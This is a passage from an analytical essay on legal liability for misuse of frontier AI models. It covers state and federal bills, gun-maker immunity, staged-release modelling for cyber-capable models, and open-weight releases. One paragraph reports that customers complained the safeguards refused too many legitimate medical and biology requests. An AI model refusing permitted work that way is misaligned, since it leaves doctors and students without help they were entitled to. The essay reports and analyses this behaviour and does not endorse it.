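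The bill sets no minimum standard for these precautions. A developer could promise weak safeguards, install them and keep the shield, unless a court decided that releasing the model was reckless. Because the developer only has to follow the protocol before release, it might also keep the shield if it later neglected the monitoring it had promised.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by making an agreement that allows a federal agency to test its models. The models wouldn't have to pass the tests.

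OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). It also hoped that state laws would help shape a national one.

Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent and recklessness were unusual tests for companies doing highly dangerous things, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly complete protection in return for very little.

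OpenAI executive Chris Lehane later said that the company's blanket support for the bill had been an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

Anthropic preferred State Senator Mary Edly-Allen's bill, *SB3261* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which would require safety plans, outside audits and a system for reporting incidents, with civil penalties for violations. Munis adds that it would make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. This could help some families, but most people harmed by misuse would gain no new right to sue.

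SB 3444 stalled in the Senate, which extended the bill's deadline three times and then, on May 22, sent it back to the Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). SB 3261 had gone to a subcommittee on AI and social media in February, but Edly-Allen got similar ideas into law through SB 315, which the governor signed in July.

Capitol News Illinois reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. The trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. Ball's certifiers would face the same difficulty.

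SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits become mandatory a year later. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois did not adopt the shield, but it also did not give victims of misuse a new way to recover their losses.

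### Overriding state law

Congress can override state tort law. In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

It isn't clear whether this would block victims' lawsuits. If "penalize" covers only fines and similar punishments, victims could still sue for damages. The framework would also let states keep enforcing laws that apply to everyone, including laws against fraud, and negligence law applies to everyone. But if Congress treated damages as a penalty, developers would be immune from liability for misuse without meeting any safety standard. The law firm Proskauer (2026) thinks the shield would serve a similar purpose to Section 230, though the legal wording differs.

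The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits or report incidents, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. It targets laws such as California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. Because it would preserve generally applicable laws, victims could probably still sue for negligence, though they might lose evidence that the state laws would have produced.

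The Act would also license private organisations to assess developers' safety, much as Ball suggests. However, the largest developers would have to hire one, and the liability shield would protect the assessors instead of the developers. Under the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), people could sue a licensed assessor over a catastrophe only if its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. If an assessor carelessly approved a model that criminals used to shut down a power grid, businesses that lost money could not recover any of it from the assessor. Such broad immunity might persuade more organisations to do the work, but it would leave the government to punish the careless ones.

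The House sent the bill to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its current term ends in early January 2027.

The federal duty of care that senators have discussed could also make it harder for victims to sue. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would combine this duty with a power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If the draft also overrode negligence law, and victims couldn't enforce the new duty in court, they would lose one claim without gaining another. The government might still prevent more harm than lawsuits do, but only if it was willing to block a profitable release.

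### The law protecting gun makers

Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the proposed shield to the legal protection that gun makers have. Dozens of American cities and counties sued the gun industry in the late 1990s and early 2000s, many to recover the cost of gun violence. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most lawsuits against makers and sellers over other people's criminal use of their guns.

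Gun makers don't have to meet a safety standard to get this protection, although the same Act requires licensed dealers to supply a lock or storage device with most handguns.

The gun industry's shield has several exceptions. Victims can sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone the seller should have known was likely to misuse it. They can also sue a company that caused the harm by knowingly breaking a law on gun sales or marketing. Buyers can sue over broken contracts, and people can sue over defects that injure them when someone uses a gun as intended or in a foreseeable way.

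The exception for defects doesn't apply if someone committed a crime by deliberately firing the gun, because the Act treats that person as the only legal cause. In 2009, the Illinois Supreme Court used this rule to bar a family from suing a manufacturer over its pistol's design. The rule applied even though the 13-year-old friend who shot their son thought the pistol was unloaded and hadn't meant to hurt him.

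A similar law for AI would probably defeat the hospital patient's claim that the model's safeguards were defective, because the hacker broke in deliberately. The Tumbler Ridge victims might do better under an exception allowing suits against companies that supply a dangerous person, if they could prove that OpenAI knew what the suspect was planning and kept giving her access.

Exceptions to a legal shield can matter a great deal. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 sued Remington, which made the rifle, under Connecticut's law on unfair trade practices. They argued that its marketing had promoted the rifle for violence. The state's highest court let that claim proceed, and in 2022 the families settled for $73 million, which Remington's insurers paid because the company had gone bankrupt. But in 2025, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a suit by Mexico against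 gun makers, ruling that Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that they had helped dealers sell guns illegally.

There is less evidence on whether immunity made gun makers more careless. Lawsuits had influenced at least one of them. In 2000, Smith & Wesson agreed with the federal government and several cities to add locks, develop guns that only their owners could fire, and hold its dealers to stricter rules. Customers boycotted the company, its owner sold it the next year, and the agreement collapsed.

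After the Act passed, annual gun production in the United States rose from about 3 million in 2005 to nearly 11 million in 2013. Immunity may have helped by keeping the industry's costs down, but many people were also buying guns because they feared new restrictions. Guns that only their owners could fire remained rare, but buyers' hostility to them could explain that just as well as the lack of lawsuits could. No study appears to have separated the Act's effect on manufacturers' precautions from these other influences.

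Even a good study of gun makers would be an imperfect guide to AI, because a gun maker has no control over a gun after selling it, while the developer of a hosted model can still monitor how it is used. Immunity could do more damage in AI by weakening the developer's incentive to keep monitoring.

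## How liability enters a release decision

A developer with a dangerous new model has to decide whether and when to release it, who gets access, which safeguards to add, and whether to host it or publish the weights. Each legal rule affects some of these choices more than others.

| Rule | Most effect on | Least effect on |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Safeguards and monitoring | Waiting for precautions that no developer has tried |
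| Strict liability | Any choice that changes how much traceable harm the model does | Open-weight release, because victims can rarely trace the harm |
| Disclosure mandate | Testing before release | Everything else, unless someone acts on the reports |
| Compulsory insurance | Whatever insurers require before they sell cover | Precautions that insurers can't assess |
| Safe harbour | The safeguards on its list | Precautions that aren't on the list |

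The timing of a release is especially hard for a court to judge, because the court must decide whether a reasonable developer would have waited and, if so, for how long.

### How long to give defenders

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how long a developer should delay the general release of a model that is good at finding software flaws. In their game, the developer moves first and chooses how many weeks defenders will have the new model while attackers have to use the previous one. The developer can also release the model to everyone immediately or withhold it from everyone.

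Defenders and attackers then race to deal with the same flaws. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Once a patch is out, they can also study it to work out what it fixes. Each side tries one step a week, and the chance of success depends on its model. These are the estimates for Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6:

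| Step | Weekly chance with Opus 4.6 | Weekly chance with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 25% chance of being completed each week takes four weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, an attacker therefore needs about seven weeks to get a working exploit, and a defender needs about ten to ship a patch. If attackers have only Opus 4.6, they need about 12 weeks, so the patch usually comes first. Users then take another nine weeks or so to install it everywhere.

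The developer chooses the number of weeks, *W*, that maximises

−*D*(*W*) − *cW*

where *D* is defenders' losses, including the cost of their work, and *c* is what each week of delay costs the developer. Landolt and colleagues measure everything in units of one week's attack on a flaw that nobody has patched, and set *c* at 0.05. With two flaws to fight over, the best head start is 24 weeks, or 168 days. Compared with an immediate public release, it reduces defenders' losses by 3.48, about a quarter, and makes attacks about a fifth less frequent. With only one flaw, the best head start is about 12 weeks.

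When attackers and defenders shared the same model, attacks became more frequent as it improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, but defenders' losses barely changed, falling from 13.79 to 13.22. The harm from a public release shows up only in comparison with a release that gave defenders a head start. Comparing total losses with and without the public release might suggest that it did almost no harm. A victim suing for negligence can use the first comparison by arguing that a reasonable developer would have staged the release. Individual victims could also sue over new attacks without crediting the developer for attacks that the model had prevented elsewhere.

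Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the 24 weeks shouldn't be taken literally. A language model, GPT-5.1, estimated the chances of success by playing five security experts and reading the results of standard tests. These simulated experts probably share the model's mistakes. When the researchers varied the estimates at random, some head start was still best in 95% of cases for Mythos Preview and in at least 80% for earlier models, but this tests only the uncertainty that the simulated experts expressed. The researchers also had no data on the cost of delay, so they chose a value from the range in which neither immediate release nor the longest possible wait was best.

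The model also leaves out competition between developers. Defenders lose their head start if attackers can get an equally good model somewhere else. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites estimates that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. A 24-week head start would just fit within that gap, but defenders would lose it if a competitor released a similar hosted model with weaker safeguards.

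### When the developer ignores most of the harm

The developer in this game treats defenders' losses as its own, which amounts to a λ of 1. A developer that cares only about money would instead maximise

−λ*D*(*W*) − *cW*

Waiting 24 weeks costs the developer 1.2 and saves it 3.48λ, where λ is the share of defenders' losses that the developer bears. The wait is therefore better for the developer than an immediate release only if λ exceeds about 0.34. If λ is 0.1, the developer has little reason to wait. Even if attackers never got the new model, defenders' losses would fall by only about 3.75, and the developer's share of that would be less than 0.4, which covers the cost of at most seven weeks of delay.

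Landolt and colleagues say that the wait a developer chooses can be too short for society, and they leave the question of how to lengthen it to future work. Liability is one way to lengthen it, and lowering the developer's cost of delay is another. If banks and software companies paid enough for early access to halve that weekly cost, the 24-week wait would be better than an immediate release at any λ above about 0.17.

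### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't make Mythos Preview generally available. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. One of them, Mozilla, reportedly used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

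Anthropic's stated reason for this decision was that attackers could use the same skills as defenders. Liability is a weak explanation, because most of the likely harm was financial loss to strangers, and a developer probably owes them nothing for that under present American law. The decision also came before the government's interventions that summer, and Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must add safeguards, didn't require it.

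That reason is believable. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the software industry needed time to prepare. But the decision was also good publicity. A commentator interviewed by Insurance Times thought the jump in ability was genuine, and that Anthropic had presented it in a way that strengthened its brand as the responsible developer. Because Anthropic sells itself on safety, it can profit from doing what it believes in, so it is hard to separate conviction from concern for reputation. Together, these motives explain the decision better than liability does.

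Liability could still have played some part, because a small share of a very large loss can be a lot of money. If the restriction prevented $10 billion of expected harm, a developer with a λ of only 0.02 would save $200 million in expected liability.

Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). The new model, Claude Fable 5, came with safeguards against hacking. The system sent questions about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Organisations that already had access to Mythos got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. There were several hundred of these organisations by then (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable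 5*).

Defenders therefore kept their head start in hacking while everyone else got the model's other abilities. This holds back less than the delay in Landolt and colleagues' game, where the developer must withhold the whole model or none of it. Revenue was the obvious motive for the general release, particularly as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Revenue does not explain the safeguards, but the explanation that fit Mythos Preview also fits them.

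Customers then pushed in the other direction. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic updated both models in September after complaints, including that they refused too many legitimate requests. Its safeguards would now interrupt 85% fewer medical and biology questions. That may have been an improvement, since many of the people refused were presumably doctors and students. But it also shows that customers can put pressure on a developer in a way future victims can't.

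OpenAI faced the same trade-off that week. It planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. It warned that Astra's safeguards might block some legitimate work.

### When the government decides

Three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company put them back on the market on July 1. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) presented the government's power to shut the models down as a risk for investors. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the United States now had a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order had called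 for a voluntary one.

Government pressure clearly explains these restrictions. Like a security standard, a government order works even if λ is zero, but it doesn't compensate victims. It also directly controls when a model is released and who can use it, whereas courts can influence these only afterwards, by awarding damages. But the officials who issue the order may care more about other things than about harm to strangers.

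In February, the government had objected to Anthropic's restrictions rather than its releases. Nolan reports that President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to allow every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a district court ruled that the government's actions were retaliation, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the label. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. If Anthropic had accepted the government's terms, victims could have sued it only once harm had occurred, and it lost business by refusing them, so this dispute is better evidence that Anthropic acts from conviction than the Mythos decision.

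The risk of a government order can also change a developer's plans in advance. In the running example with a λ of 0.1, basic release makes 280 and safeguarded release makes 252. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that officials will order the withdrawal of a basic release, costing the developer 90, but they won't withdraw a model with strong safeguards. Basic release is then worth 250, so the developer adds the safeguards. If officials are just as likely to withdraw a safeguarded model, the threat gives the developer no reason to add safeguards.

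### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares in the United States must tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic's list of risks was unusually long. It took up 93 of the 335 pages in the company's IPO filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compared it with other technology companies' lists and counted 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's.

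Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its business would suffer if criminals did damage with its models, "or if our model guardrails or safeguards fail to prevent such misuse". The filing's examples include malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, according to Nolan. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that a severe incident could expose the company to liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust. The company also warns that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the harm.

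These warnings show that Anthropic's lawyers consider liability for misuse possible, but they include no estimate of how likely the company thinks it is. Companies also have a reason to list every risk they can think of, since investors may sue over one they left out.

Anthropic separately warns about AI agents that cause harm while working for a user. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company expects possibly large claims and isn't sure who would be responsible or whether its contracts would protect it. The warning would cover an agent that empties the wrong bank account by mistake, even though that isn't misuse.

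In the filing, Anthropic also warns investors that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if tests show that a model needs more work, and that this could hurt its competitive position and its relationships with customers. Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, because it wants to look like a normal company.

An honest filing could still contain little about the harm to other people, because investors need to know what misuse may cost the company, which is λ times the harm. In the running example, a developer that expects to bear only 4 of the 200 in harm could describe the 4 accurately and never mention the other 196. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains about this gap and wants a second prospectus about the risks to the public. If λ were higher, the ordinary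 prospectus would have to cover more of those risks.

Anthropic also warns, in a statement Ortutay quotes, that a serious incident with any developer's model could damage the industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses". This supports the earlier suggestion that developers share the blame for each other's scandals, and it means that even a careful developer can't control some of its expected losses.

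Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This lets directors accept lower profits for a safer release. But under Delaware law the people affected can't sue to enforce this duty, so it doesn't compensate anyone, and the directors decide how much it affects releases.

### Publishing the weights

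Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested what they could do if someone tampered with them. Zhang reports that the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add some new biological capability, and the company went ahead with it.

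Fear of liability would have favoured hosting gpt-oss, so that OpenAI could monitor its users, unless the company expected victims to have trouble tracing an attack to an open-weight model. Victims would also have had trouble proving that an attack depended on gpt-oss, because criminals could have downloaded a similar model from DeepSeek. Liability may therefore not have deterred OpenAI, but that doesn't explain why it wanted to publish the weights. Competition with the Chinese developers is a plausible reason. No law required the release or, apparently, prevented it. The tests suggest that OpenAI cared about misuse out of conviction or concern for its reputation, although they also gave it evidence to show a court.

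Liability could stop some open-weight releases that are good for society. Suppose a firm earns 150 from such a release, misuse costs third parties 300, and researchers and small businesses gain 200 that the firm can't charge for. The release is worth 150 + 200 − 300 = 50 to society. If the firm pays for a share λ of the harm, it makes 150 − 300λ, so it releases the model if λ is below 1/2. Under full liability it would lose 150, so it doesn't release the model and society loses the gain of 50.

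A subsidy of more than 150 for the release would solve this, as would a negligence rule under which the court counted the 200 and found the release reasonable. Both require somebody to estimate the 200. Özcan and colleagues found limited evidence on the economic value of open-weight AI. They cite a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and a study's projection that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of GDP worldwide. Neither figure measures the value of model weights, and if the true value were a quarter lower than 200, the release would have no net benefit.

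The firm may also have an alternative to publishing the weights or releasing nothing. Suppose it could host the model instead:

| Release | Firm earns | Others gain | Misuse costs | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 150 | 200 | 300 | 50 |
| Hosted | 120 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Hosting is now better for society, and the firm chooses it if λ is above 1/8. Full liability no longer blocks a useful model, because the firm can still make 60 by hosting it. Liability for open weights is therefore more likely to be harmful when the developer cannot afford servers. A large company usually can afford them, but a university laboratory may not.

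This assumes that λ is the same for both releases. If victims of the open-weight model are only a tenth as likely to recover their losses, the firm makes 150 − 30λ from publishing the weights and 120 − 60λ from hosting. Publishing is then more profitable at any λ, and stricter liability increases its advantage. A law that made tracing unnecessary, such as a tax or a required bond for open-weight releases of dangerous models, could correct this, but it would require an estimate of the harm in advance.

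### After the download

A developer that can be sued for misuse of a hosted model has a reason to keep improving its safeguards. With open weights, liability can influence the developer only before release, when it must guess how criminals will alter the model and what courts will decide years later. It must also rely on tests, which can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 (quoted in Zhang).

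Victims may have a better claim against whoever modified the model than against the original developer. A person who removes the safeguards and posts the result online knows what he has done, and probably finds it harder to argue that the release was reasonable. But he may be anonymous and is unlikely to have much money. His breach of the developer's licence doesn't help victims directly, because they aren't parties to it.

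Some of those who modify models are ordinary businesses. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards when they trained it for a new purpose, and standard tests often didn't detect the change. If a shop did this to its customer-service chatbot, and a criminal then used the chatbot to write malware, a court might ask whether the shop had retested it. Retesting would be a lot to ask of a small shop, but less to ask of a company that hosts modified models for thousands of customers. Such a company can also keep records, close accounts and replace a faulty version, so making it liable would restore some of the control that the developer gave up, though it wouldn't affect a criminal who runs the model at home.

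Other developers are beyond the reach of American courts, which can generally hear a claim against a foreign company only if it has enough of a connection to the place where the victim sues. Even a victim who wins may find that the company has no assets there to collect. Such a developer's λ could be close to zero for harm in the United States, regardless of American liability rules.

Strict domestic liability may achieve less if foreign developers release equivalent models. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. Suppose that, in the first version of the example, a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model whenever the American firm withholds its own. American liability then prevents none of the 300 in harm, the public still gets the 200 in benefits, and the American firm loses 150 in earnings. But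 if the foreign model arrives six months later, defenders have six months to prepare, provided that someone gives them access to the American model. The case for domestic liability therefore weakens as the delay before an equivalent foreign release gets shorter.

### What happened to medical implants

The best evidence that fear of liability can stop a useful product comes from medicine. Implant makers buy polymers, the materials in plastics, from suppliers that also sell them for many other uses. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied what happened when American suppliers suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits over implants.

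Galasso and Luo used the same method as the study of breach-notification laws, comparing the change in the affected group with the change in a similar, unaffected group. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. They found that the suppliers' liability had a large negative effect on innovation in implants but no significant effect on patents for the polymers.

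The damage therefore fell on the suppliers' customers. This makes sense if implants brought a supplier little revenue but a lot of legal risk. Suppose a supplier earns $1 million a year from an implant maker and expects $5 million in legal costs. It will stop selling to that customer, even if patients value the implants at $100 million, unless the customer can pay much more or take over the risk.

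An AI developer is in a similar position, because it supplies one model for thousands of purposes. If security researchers account for 1% of its revenue and most of its expected lawsuits, it may cut them off and keep everyone else. That would seem sensible to the developer, but it would deny the model to some of the people who fix security flaws. Early access instead gives defenders the model first, so a liability rule that treats them the same as other users of hacking tools could discourage it.

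Misuse of an AI model mostly harms strangers, whereas implants hurt the patients who received them. The developer of a hosted model also has more control than a polymer supplier, who could do little about how a surgeon used an implant. The developer can check who its customers are and what they do, which lets it reduce its legal risk without abandoning a whole field, so the effect on innovation may be smaller. Open-weight developers have less of this control and are more like the polymer suppliers.

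Liability also seems to have improved some products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study of leading medical device companies by Galasso and Luo, found that lawsuits appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices. It also found that lawsuits led to fewer new products from the companies sued and from others making the same kinds of device. The decline didn't spread to other kinds of device, and the companies didn't slow their patenting. Fewer new products isn't necessarily a loss, since some of the missing ones may have been dangerous.

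None of the AI releases described above is direct evidence of either effect. A developer that delayed a model because its lawyers were worried would have little reason to announce it. Researchers could look for changes in what developers release after a state adopts a new liability law. But developers usually release a model nationwide, so there may be no unaffected state to compare. Internal emails disclosed in lawsuits may be more revealing.
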